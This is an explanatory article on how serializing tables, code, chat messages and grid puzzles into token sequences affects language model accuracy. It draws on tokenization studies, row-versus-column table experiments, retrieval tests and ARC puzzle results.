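# How the serialization of structured inputs changes what language models perceive and do

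## How tables, grids, code and images become sequences of tokens

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens. In text a token is usually a word fragment, and in an image it is usually a small square. Much of what people give these models has some other shape. A spreadsheet has rows and columns, a program has nested blocks, and a screenshot has height and width. Software must therefore write the content out as one sequence before the model can use it. This step is called serialization. The same content can be serialized in many ways, and experiments since 2023 have shown that the choice can change a model's answers and its test score. Researchers call this format sensitivity.

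### From text to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that translation systems could handle words missing from their vocabulary.

The method starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with the words low, lowest, newer and wider, each followed by an end mark. The first merge joins r and the end mark, which occur together in newer and wider. Next l and o merge into lo, then lo and w into low, then e and the marked r into a word-final er. After these four merges the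 tokenizer can split lower, which is not one of the four words, into low and er. The vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one symbol per merge, and the developer chooses the number of merges.

To encode new text, the tokenizer replays its merges in the order it learned them. A given text therefore always produces the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, though, so they can also spell the same text in other ways. The word "cat" with a space before it might be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds of token spellings for "Hello, world", and the number grows exponentially with length. The canonical spelling can differ from the one a person would guess. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Thing" into "T"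 and "hing", although "Th" is in its vocabulary. One can test whether a token sequence is canonical by turning it back into text, encoding that text again, and checking whether the same tokens return.

Instruction-tuned models keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens in a non-canonical way, even though they are trained almost entirely on canonical sequences. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested randomly chosen tokenizations on 20 benchmarks, mostly in English. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. The output of base models, which have not yet had the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, degenerated into misspelled nonsense. The tolerance is weaker across languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical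 Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages and measured average relative losses of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B.

An unusual tokenization can also improve accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as commas do in 1,000,000, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

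Ordinary users never type a non-canonical sequence, though software can create one by turning a model's output into text and encoding it again. But users make small changes to the text all the time, and those change the canonical tokens. In program code, for example, tokenizers split text according to letter statistics rather than the programming language's grammar. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example in which .factorial is split into .factor and ial. Adding a space after the dot makes no difference to the compiler, but it changes the tokens to a dot and a whole word, factorial. Tokenizers also differ between models. Even Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary, so they can split the same line of code differently.

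### Position and attention

Most current language models are transformers, a design from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer with material from other tokens. The updating step is attention. From each token the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens that are visible to it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

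Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Models that generate text add a mask so that each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on token order, so developers have to add position information. One widespread method, rotary position encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position in the sequence. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) explains that some parts of the vectors rotate quickly and distinguish nearby tokens, while others rotate slowly and track long distances.

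That distance is measured along a single line, but a table has two dimensions. When a table with 30 columns is written out row by row, a cell is one cell away from its right-hand neighbour and 30 cells away from the one directly below it, and each cell may take several tokens. Nothing in the sequence marks one cell as below another, so the model has to work that out by counting cells or matching them to headers, and a grid puzzle has no headers.

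Attention links any two positions in one layer, however far apart, so a transformer could in principle relate the two cells as directly as two neighbouring words. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does so. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed simplified attention networks and found two opposing effects. Rotary encoding and similar schemes weaken attention with distance inside each layer, while the mask, over many layers, shifts influence toward the earliest tokens. This shift might give a header line at the top of a table more influence than a cell in the middle, but their analysis does not cover tables.

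In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model recovers a relation more reliably when the related items are close together in the sequence, which they call relational locality. Their lookup tests on three small models fit this hypothesis. Row-by-row text worked better for tall tables and column-by-column text worked better for wide ones, though they identify no mechanism.

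### One table in four formats

Take a stock list with three parts. As CSV (comma-separated values), it has one line of labels and then one line per row:

```
part,code,stock
bolt,0071,12
hinge,0460,3
bracket,0318,40
```

JSON, the usual format for data that programs exchange, is most often written with one object per row:

```
[{"part": "bolt", "code": "0071", "stock": 12},
 {"part": "hinge", "code": "0460", "stock": 3},
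 {"part": "bracket", "code": "0318", "stock": 40}]
```

Key-value records do much the same with less punctuation:

```
part: bolt; code: 0071; stock: 12
part: hinge; code: 0460; stock: 3
part: bracket; code: 0318; stock: 40
```

Column lists turn the table on its side:

```
part: bolt, hinge, bracket
code: 0071, 0460, 0318
stock: 12, 3, 40
```

Now ask how many hinges are in stock. The answer, 3, has to be tied to the label "stock" and to the name "hinge". Counting every label and every value as one step, the distances are these:

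| Format | From "stock" to 3 | From "hinge" to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 6 | 2 |
| JSON | 1 | 4 |
| Key-value records | 1 | 4 |
| Column lists | 2 | 8 |

These differences hardly matter in a table this small, but they do in one with 1,000 rows. In the last row of the CSV version, the stock figure is 3,000 steps after its label. In the column lists, it is 2,002 steps after the name of its part. In JSON and key-value records, it is still 1 step after its label and 4 steps after the part name, but these formats need 3,000 labels, while CSV needs three.

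It is unclear how much repeating the labels in every row improves accuracy. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found JSON slightly more accurate for table questions than Markdown or LaTeX, which give the headers once at the start, and links the advantage to JSON's repeated labels. *JTON* (2026) tested a format that writes the labels only once. Across ten models, it used 32% fewer tokens than compact JSON and was 0.3 points more accurate. Both results are averages over many tables, which can hide large effects in opposite directions.

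All four versions of the stock list contain the same cells, labels and grouping into rows, but they differ in what they leave implicit. The quotation marks in JSON show that 0071 is text. In the other three versions, as written here, a reader could take it for the number 71. Column lists match values to rows only by position, so if the software skips one blank cell, every later value in that column ends up in the wrong row.

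More complicated tables lose more information. *LTEM* (2026) points out that CSV and plain Markdown cannot faithfully represent a merged cell, or a header such as "2025" that spans four quarterly columns. HTML and LaTeX can represent both, but they use more tokens. Comparing HTML with Markdown on such a table does not strictly test format sensitivity, because the content changes too. However, the lost information does not necessarily lower accuracy. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compared HTML and Markdown on open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V. On MultiHiertt, a benchmark built around tables with layered headers, Markdown's accuracy stayed between 0.7 points below HTML's and 1.2 points above it.

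### Chats and images

A chat is a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". A chat template is the fixed markup that turns this list into one string. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* warns that these formats differ greatly between models. The string is converted into a sequence of tokens, which the model continues. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, this is all a language model does, with or without chat training.

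For an image, the software typically cuts the picture into small squares called patches and arranges them as a sequence of tokens. A cut can run through the middle of a digit. Tables can also be given to a model as images. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, Qwen 3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V received each table as a 64-token image, and their scores ranged from 0.7 points lower to 8.5 points higher than with Markdown text.

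### Three ways serialization can do harm

Sometimes the model misreads the data and, when asked for the hinge's stock, returns the hinge's code or the bolt's stock. The prompt contained the necessary information, but the model failed to connect it correctly, so placing the relevant items close together may help.

In other cases the model has the facts right, but the format triggers a behavior learned in training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" It replied that this was incorrect, then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Their explanation is that post-training data come in batches, each meant to teach one behavior, and that models also learn accidental links between that behavior and the phrasing or layout of the batch's prompts. Rearranging cells would not fix this kind of failure.

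The evaluator can also misread a correct answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B the same science questions in 12 prompt templates. Under rule-based scoring, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

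A score alone cannot separate these causes, which is a problem with the early reports that made format sensitivity famous. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as separators and capital letters and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points on LLaMA-2-13B. The median difference between the highest and lowest scores, which they call the spread, was much smaller, at 7.5 points across models and settings.

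He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, wrote whole prompts, with the same instructions, examples and questions, as plain text, Markdown, YAML (an indented format common in settings files) and JSON, and ran them on two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. The newer GPT-4 version, GPT-4-1106-preview, did better with Markdown (81.3%) than with JSON (73.9%). The abstract reports a variation of up to 40% for GPT-3.5 on code translation, but the largest gap in the paper's main results for that task is about 12 points.

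The prompts being compared also did not always have identical content. In a task of picking out names in financial documents, GPT-3.5 scored 37.2 with plain text but 24.6 with YAML. The YAML prompt printed in the appendix lacks the plain-text prompt's sample answer and its instruction for documents that contain no names. These omissions may explain part of the gap, although both GPT-4 versions did best with YAML on this task.

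The study's most dramatic result is on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. GPT-4-32k solved 76.2% of them when the prompt was plain text and 22% when it was JSON. He and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that, with JSON, the model mostly wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before producing any code. The 22% is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4-32k could read JSON or program. The other three models did not do this, and GPT-4-1106-preview's scores on HumanEval differed by only 3.7 points between its best and worst formats, which could be due to chance. *PromptResponse* (2026) recast the same benchmark in JSON, Markdown and YAML and found at most slight gains in task performance.

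## Tables written by row or by column

Software usually writes a table in row-major order, which means row by row, with the column names once at the top. In column-major order, it writes one whole column, then the next. Researchers working on tables have been concerned with format since at least 2023, when Sui, Zhou and colleagues published *Table Meets LLM*, an early benchmark.

When tables are written row by row, models get worse at some table tasks as the tables get wider. The drop could come from the width itself or from the writing order, since each extra column lengthens every written row and pushes the headers further from their values. Ma and colleagues separated the two explanations by writing the same tables both row by row and column by column.

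### The same table in both orders

Each of their synthetic tables has 256 cells. The model is given a value in one column and has to find the value in another column of the same row, like looking up Bob's salary in a staff list. The row-major prompt resembles the CSV version of the stock list in the previous section, and the column-major prompt resembles the column lists, with each header directly before its values.

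The tables came in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns (64×4) to 4 rows by 64 columns (4×64). Each shape had 300 tables, each written in both orders, for a total of 3,000 prompts per model. The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. All are open models from 2024 with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Model | 64×4 | 16×16 | 4×64 |
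|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | row-major ahead by 42.3 points | row-major ahead by 1.3 | column-major ahead by 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | row-major ahead by 51.7 | row-major ahead by 6.0 | column-major ahead by 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | row-major ahead by 54.0 | column-major ahead by 17.7 | column-major ahead by 59.0 |

So the better order depends on the shape of the table. On square tables, the differences between the two orders were small enough to be due to chance for the two Qwen models, but Phi-3.5-mini did clearly better with column-major text.

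Even with the better order for each table shape, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It scored about 49% on 64×4 tables in row-major order and about 42% on 4×64 tables in column-major order. With the orders swapped, it scored 6.7% and 2.7%, respectively.

### Where the wrong answers came from

Every value occurs only once in its table, so Ma and colleagues could trace each wrong answer back to a cell. When Qwen2.5-Coder-3B read 4×64 tables in row-major order, it gave a value from the right row in 69% of cases and from the right column in 4%. When it read 64×4 tables in column-major order, it gave a value from the right column in 77% of cases and from the right row in 7%. Picking cells at random would be right 25% of the time for the dimension with four options and 1.6% for the one with 64. The model therefore mostly found the right record but the wrong field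 in row-major text, and the right field but the wrong record in column-major text. The other two models showed the same reversal.

A scoring artifact cannot explain this pattern. The scoring program took the first six-digit number in the reply that appeared in the table, so extra words or punctuation did not lower a model's score. The program found such a number in at least 95% of replies, and the few failures cannot account for gaps of 35 to 59 points. A faulty scorer also would not explain why errors cluster in the correct row under one order and in the correct column under the other.

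Part of the gap, however, comes from the number of options a model has to choose from. Suppose a model always finds the right row in row-major text and then guesses the column. It will score 25% with four columns and 1.6% with 64. If it always finds the right column in column-major text and guesses the row, it will score 1.6% on the four-column table and 25% on the 64-column one. Such guessing alone would produce a 23-point gap whose direction depends on the table's shape. The measured gaps are larger because the models did better than guessing when they had only four options.

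### Distance or counting?

Relational locality attributes such errors to distance in the sequence. We can check how much of the results this explains using a table with R rows and C columns, counting every header and value as one cell.

In row-major order, the headers fill the first C cells, so the header of column c is cell c. The value in row r of that column is cell rC + c, because the header line and r − 1 earlier rows come before its row. The header is therefore rC cells before the value in every column. In a 64-column table, that distance is 64 cells for row 1 and 256 for row 4. Two values in the same row, in columns a and b, are only |a − b| cells apart.

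In column-major order, each column takes R + 1 cells, one for the header and R for the values. A header is only r cells before its value in row r. Two values in the same row, in columns a and b, are |a − b|(R + 1) cells apart. In a 64×4 table, that is 65 cells for neighbouring columns and 195 for the first and last.

Averaged over all rows and all pairs of columns, the distances are:

| Order and relation | Formula | 64×4 | 4×64 |
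|---|---|---|---|
| Row-major, header to value | C(R + 1)/2 | 130 | 160 |
| Row-major, two values in one row | (C + 1)/3 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Column-major, header to value | (R + 1)/2 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| Column-major, two values in one row | (R + 1)(C + 1)/3 | 108.3 | 108.3 |

These averages do not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. In row-major text, the models lost track of the column when the table was wide, but the average distance from header to value is only slightly longer in wide tables than in tall ones (160 cells versus 130). In column-major text, they lost track of the row when the table was tall, but the average distance between two values in one row is the same for both shapes.

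How far the model has to count depends heavily on the number of columns. In row-major text with 64 columns, it may have to match the 37th value in a row to the 37th header, while with four columns it never has to count past four. Ma and colleagues similarly describe the difficulty as mapping headers to positions, but they did not test counting separately from distance.

They also tested a second set of tables in which the numbers of rows and columns varied independently, and the results again suggest that the problem is counting. Doubling the rows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.80, while doubling the columns multiplied them by 0.41. A model that starts at 50% accuracy would fall to 44% with twice the rows and to 29% with twice the columns. In row-major text, both changes roughly double the average distance between header and value, so they should have had similar effects if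 distance were the problem.

### Headers beside their values

The main experiment changed two things at once. Row-major text had all its headers at the top, while column-major text had each header beside its values. The second set of tables included a third layout, which is column-major but keeps all the headers at the top. With the stock list, it would look something like this:

```
column order: part, code, stock
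bolt, hinge, bracket
0071, 0460, 0318
12, 3, 40
```

When a table is written column by column with its headers on a separate line, the model has to count lists to find the column and then count along that list to find the row. Accuracy in this format averaged 6.0% over 16 table shapes, with 150 tables per shape. Putting each header beside its values, without changing the order of the values, raised accuracy to 36.4%. Transposing a spreadsheet is therefore a bad idea if the column names stay on a separate line.

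Row-major text averaged 34.0% on the same tables, close to the 36.4% for column-major text, but which order scored higher depended on the table's shape. On 4×32 tables, column-major text scored 58.0% and row-major text 8.0%. On 32×4 tables, row-major text scored 52.0% and column-major text 21.3%.

Relational locality predicts that JSON with one object per row will beat both orders on tables like these, because it keeps both relations close, but the experiments did not test that format. Ma and colleagues planned a related test with coordinate labels but discarded it after an audit found that the prompts repeated the row's identifying value beside every cell, which effectively gave each row a label.

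### The same records, scattered

Keeping related items together also helped in a test with no rows or columns, so counting cannot be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B a list of labelled records such as Red=apple, Red=violin and Blue=apple, in which records with the same label formed a group. Any two groups shared exactly one value, and the model had to name that value for a given pair. In this example, Red and Blue share apple.

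Only the order of the records changed between prompts, and it ranged from one block per group to fully interleaved groups. With 8 values per group, accuracy fell from 36% in single blocks to 24% when fully interleaved. With 16, it fell from 33% to 11%. Each record carries its own label, so the model doesn't need to match positions, and the scattering alone must have caused the drop.

The effect is smaller than the one in tables, though, and it comes from a single model that got most of the questions wrong even in the best order.

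### Attention to the right cell

Two studies examined which cells models attend to when they read a table. *TABQAWORLD* marked the cells that matter for each of 20 questions about a table of industrial plants, such as how many of the plants are in Algeria, and compared the marks with a model's attention. The attention matched the marks more closely when the table was given as an image, and was more spread out when it was given as text.

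On WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.8% with tables given as images. With tables given as text, it scored 72.2% for JSON, 71.2% for Markdown and 70.7% for LaTeX. JSON's slight lead over the other text formats is not reliable, because the differences are well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each score. On MMTU, a harder collection of table tasks, Markdown scored higher than JSON, at 36.4% to 30.3%.

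A link between attention and accuracy does not prove that one causes the other. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested for causation more directly by blocking attention to the table in one quarter of a model's layers at a time. In five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, blocking either of the first two quarters cut accuracy by 44 to 65 points.

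They also found that attention is broad in the early layers and narrows to a few relevant cells in the middle ones. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was asked which nation won the most gold medals, its attention concentrated on the cell "China" and the header "Gold". In a set of 200 lookup questions, the middle layers had missed the correct cell in 53% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B and 74% of those by Qwen2.5-7B.

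That fits the wrong-cell errors in the row and column experiment, although Wang and colleagues compared two row-by-row formats rather than the two orders. They found that attention in the early layers was more dispersed with HTML than with Markdown.

### When training used a different format

A model can also do badly with a format simply because it was trained on another one. The clearest example is GRAB, a system that Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues (2026) describe in *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering*. GRAB leaves the language model, here Qwen3-4B, unchanged and trains a small network alongside it. The network converts the table into a graph that links rows, columns and repeated values, then gives the language model a compressed version of the graph together with the table's text.

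On StructQA, a test of how well models understand table structure, GRAB scored 84.8% with the text format from its training. When the researchers changed the format without retraining, the score fell to 67.5% with Markdown and 45.7% with CSV. A new version trained on Markdown scored 87.4%, and one trained on CSV scored 85.5%.

Qwen3-4B without the extra network did about equally badly with both formats, at 21.9% for Markdown and 20.7% for CSV, so the 39-point loss came from the mismatch between training and use, not from CSV itself. StructQA was an extreme case, and on three other benchmarks the switch to CSV lowered scores by between 5 and 8 points. Still, anyone who trains a model on tables should use the format it will be given later.

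### Finding the right table

Format can also cause trouble before a model reads the table. When a collection holds thousands of tables, search software first has to find the relevant one. It typically converts the question and the text of each table into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the tables whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

Bhandari, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability*, tested four search models on tables written in more than a dozen formats and measured how often each model ranked the right table first. On WikiTableQuestions, MPNet did so for 25% of questions when the tables were in TSV, a format like CSV with tabs instead of commas, but for only 9% when they were in HTML.

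No format was best for every model. On that benchmark, ReasonIR did best with XML and BGE-M3 with values separated by vertical bars. On a collection of about 170,000 tables, the gap between the best and worst format was 24 to 26 points for all four search models. However, some of those formats changed more than punctuation, by shuffling rows or columns or adding information about data types. These scores come from rankings, not written answers, so answer parsing cannot explain the gaps.

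One remedy is to embed each table in several formats and average the results. In the overall comparison, this ranked the right table higher than any single format did, but it multiplies the computation needed. Bhandari and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the average from one format. For MPNet on WikiTableQuestions, the network narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats from 16 points to 8. For SPLADE, which represents a text by weighted words, it made results worse, and the score with CSV on the large collection dropped from 33% to 16%.

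### Larger models and more ordinary tables

The evidence so far comes mostly from small models, and larger ones may have much less trouble. In the *JTON* comparison, ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did about equally well with compact JSON and with the new label-saving format. On simple lookups, the task closest to the row and column experiment, they scored 95.7% with both formats. The tables had 20 to 25 rows, and one, with 25 weather stations and 10 columns, had nearly as many cells as the synthetic tables.

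Larger models probably account for much of that high score, but the tables were also easier than the synthetic ones. In the synthetic tables the possible answers were all six-digit numbers, so a model could not tell from a value which column it belonged to. In an ordinary table a model can often tell a temperature from a date or a name without looking at the header.

The samples in *JTON* are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each model answered 35 questions per format. The average difference of 0.3 points comes from 208 correct answers instead of 207, out of 350. GPT-5.1 scored 8.6 points lower with the new format, or three questions, and Kimi K2 scored 5.7 points higher, or two questions. With 35 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 8 points. All ten models also answered the same 35 questions, so the 350 answers are less informative than answers to 350 different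 questions would be.

The new format's designer also ran the test. More importantly, both formats write tables row by row, so the result does not show whether row or column order matters for these models.

*TABQAWORLD* reports results for a newer model, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. With JSON, LaTeX and Markdown, the model scored between 86% and 88% on WikiTableQuestions and between 69% and 71% on MMQA, a benchmark with several linked tables per question. But on MMTU it scored 46.5% with both JSON and LaTeX, and 64.6% with Markdown.

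Capable models can therefore still show large differences between formats, but this gap depended on the software around the model. When that software also had GPT-5.4 predict basic facts about the table at each step, such as its column names and number of rows, the model scored 70.7% on MMTU with JSON, 65.7% with LaTeX and 67.7% with Markdown. The published prompt also includes the first 15 rows as JSON at every step, whatever the main format, which may make the formats harder to compare.

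None of these studies compares row-major with column-major text on a large model, so they don't show how much of the 35-to-59-point gap remains in current models.

### Using a query instead

For exact lookups in real applications, Ma and colleagues recommend SQL, the standard language for database queries, or dataframes, which are tables held in program code. The hinge question from the previous section becomes:

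```
SELECT stock FROM parts WHERE part = 'hinge';
```

The database finds the cell by its column name and the condition on the row, so the table's serialization order doesn't matter. The model needs only the column names and the result. It can still choose the wrong column or misspell a value, but it no longer has to match the 37th value to the 37th header.

Code is even more useful for calculations. Varriale and colleagues tested GRAB on 15 tables, with questions that test finding data separately from computing with it. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answer. On questions that required counting all the rows or entries, the extra network raised the score from 8.6 to 54.9. On questions about the average of a whole column, the score was 1.2 with or without the network. A better representation of the table did not help the model add up a long list and divide,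 which code can do in one line.

But queries need reasonably clean data. Varriale and colleagues point out that SQL works poorly with messy tables, implicit relationships and tables mixed with free text. If a column of dates contains "1990", "about 1985" and "unknown", a simple query for everything before 1988 may miss the "about 1985" row, which a person or a model reading the text would include.

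In such cases the table has to go into the prompt as text. Removing columns the question does not need should help, since extra columns did the most damage in row-major text. Keeping each header close to its values should help too, but repeating the headers in every row takes many tokens. In *JTON*, a table of 20 tweets took 3,673 tokens as compact JSON and 1,303 as CSV. For a table with few rows and many columns, column-major text can keep each header beside its values using fewer tokens, because it writes each header only once.

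Even a successful query can still leave the model with a large table to read, because the result goes back to the model as text, often as JSON, and may contain hundreds of rows.

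## Grid puzzles written as text

Column names help a model locate values in a table, but the cells of a grid puzzle are identified only by their positions. The best-known grid puzzles come from ARC, a reasoning test that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in 2025.

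ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with games in March 2026. The player receives a 64×64 grid in 16 colours, presses a key or clicks a cell, and receives the next grid (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap, so a model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. People can solve all the games, but the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

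### A grid as digits

Software usually writes an ARC grid row by row, with one digit for each colour. In the usual numbering 0 is black and 3 is green, so a green diagonal on a black background looks like this:

```
30000
03000
00300
00030
00003
```

If each cell and each line break is one token, vertical neighbours are six tokens apart in a grid five cells wide, 31 apart in the widest ARC puzzles and 65 apart in an ARC-AGI-3 game.

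Merged digits add to the difficulty. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which groups digits in threes, would split the five rows into 300 and 00, 030 and 00, 003 and 00, 000 and 30, and 000 and 03. The green cell in each row is then part of a different token, and no token stands for a green cell alone. To detect the diagonal, a model has to identify which digit of each of these tokens is the 3.

Digits have the advantage of being familiar to models. The foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour numbering. The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. A new way of writing the grids could therefore lower a score just because the model has seen less of it.

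Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025), in *The role of positional encodings in the ARC BENCHMARK*, directly tested the effect of vertical distance. They chose a puzzle in which a row fills with colour if the cells at its two ends match, and rotated every example 90 degrees to make a version in which the lines ran down columns. They trained one copy of CodeT5+, an older code model, on 1,000 horizontal examples and another on 1,000 vertical ones. The horizontal copy did considerably better, although the rule was the same.

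CodeT5+ favours tokens that are close together. When Costa and colleagues changed its position encoding to favour the matching end cells of each vertical line, accuracy on the vertical version rose sharply. So distance probably caused at least part of the gap, but the change also indicated which cells mattered.

### Finding an X among dots

An ARC puzzle tests several abilities at once. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separately tested whether models can find a cell. They put a single X in a square grid of dots and asked which quadrant it was in. The grids ranged from 2×2 to 300×300, with ten trials per size for each model.

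| Model | Five smallest sizes | Five largest sizes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 98% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 98% | 58% |

Guessing would score 25%, so GPT-4o did no better than chance on the largest grids. Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, with a standard error as high as 7 points, so the difference between Claude's scores with and without thinking is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

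Most errors came from misplacing the X. The models usually named the quadrant that matched where they had placed it, except near the dividing lines. A quadrant answer can also be correct even when the X is misplaced by dozens of cells. When Bai and colleagues asked for the exact coordinates of the X after a reflection, all four models scored 0% on the five largest grid sizes, which went up to 200×200.

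The original grids had a space between dots. OpenAI's tokenizer turned each dot and its space into one token, so a row of 300 dots took 300 tokens. Without the spaces, it packed up to 32 dots into a token, and the same row could take as few as ten. Accuracy on the quadrant task clearly improved. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had less to count and that the X stood out more. They could check the token explanation only for the OpenAI models, because Anthropic's tokenizer is private.

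But shorter sequences did not always help. In grids of alternating dots and hyphens, the characters also merged into pairs, but the models did worse on these grids than on the originals, possibly because such patterns are rare in training data.

Removing the spaces also hurt performance in a word search, where the models had to find a hidden word in a grid of letters. As the grid grew, accuracy fell faster without spaces than with them, because the tokenizer joined letters into chunks that often did not match the hidden word. Every letter matters in a word search, unlike in a run of dots, where only the number of dots matters. ARC grids are more like the word search, since any cell's colour may be part of the rule.

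Performance on the word search also varied by direction. The models did best on words written from left to right, second best on words written from right to left, and worst on words written from bottom to top. Backward words are unusual in ordinary text too, but their letters are next to each other in the sequence, which again suggests that distance matters.

### What ARC solvers changed

People who train their own models can prevent digits from merging into one token. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, describe the system that won the 2024 ARC competition. They cut the model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each cell took one token and strings such as 30 or 003 could not be merged. They did not measure how much this change contributed on its own. Users of a closed model cannot change its vocabulary, but they can put a separator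 between cells, which usually makes the sequence longer.

Franzen and colleagues also gave the model 16 views of each puzzle. Most ARC rules still work if one rotates or mirrors every grid or swaps the colours consistently. The researchers used each of a square's eight rotations and mirror images twice, with different random colours and a different order of examples. Rotating a grid by 90 degrees turns its columns into rows, so vertically adjacent cells that were far apart in the sequence end up next to each other.

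Extra views also help with mistakes in writing the answer. The model writes its answer one cell at a time and cannot change earlier cells, so an early error can lead to errors in later ones. In a rotated view, it starts from another corner and may get the difficult cells right.

To choose between candidate answers, the system turns each candidate to match every view, has the model calculate its probability there, and multiplies the results:

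score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P₁₆(s)

Multiplying probabilities across views penalizes an answer that looks good in only one of them. Suppose candidate A has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01 in two views, while candidate B has 0.3 in both. A has a slightly higher average (0.305 versus 0.3), but B has a much higher product (0.09 versus 0.006).

There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Let P be the true distribution over answers, and let P̄ be the geometric mean of the distributions from m views, divided by a constant Z so that its probabilities add up to one. Ranking answers by P̄ is the same as ranking them by the product. The distance from the truth, measured by KL divergence, is then

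KL(P ‖ P̄) = average of KL(P ‖ Pⱼ) over the m views + log Z

Z is at most one, so log Z is zero or negative. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the single views are on average, and its advantage grows as the views disagree more.

The table shows how accuracy on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of the first ARC set rose as Franzen and colleagues added each step, with two guesses per puzzle.

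| System | Llama-3.2-3B | NeMo-Minitron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + training on the puzzle's own examples | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one candidate from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + selection by product across views | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + a more thorough search for candidates | 61.4% | 71.6% |

The largest gain came from training on the puzzle's own examples, which has little to do with how the grid is written. The 16 views added 12 and 18 points, but they also gave the model 16 attempts instead of two, which may explain part of the gain. The product step is a cleaner test because it chooses from the same 16 candidates, and it added 5 to 7 points. In the final system, choosing by product scored 71.6%, compared with 66.6% for choosing by average probability.

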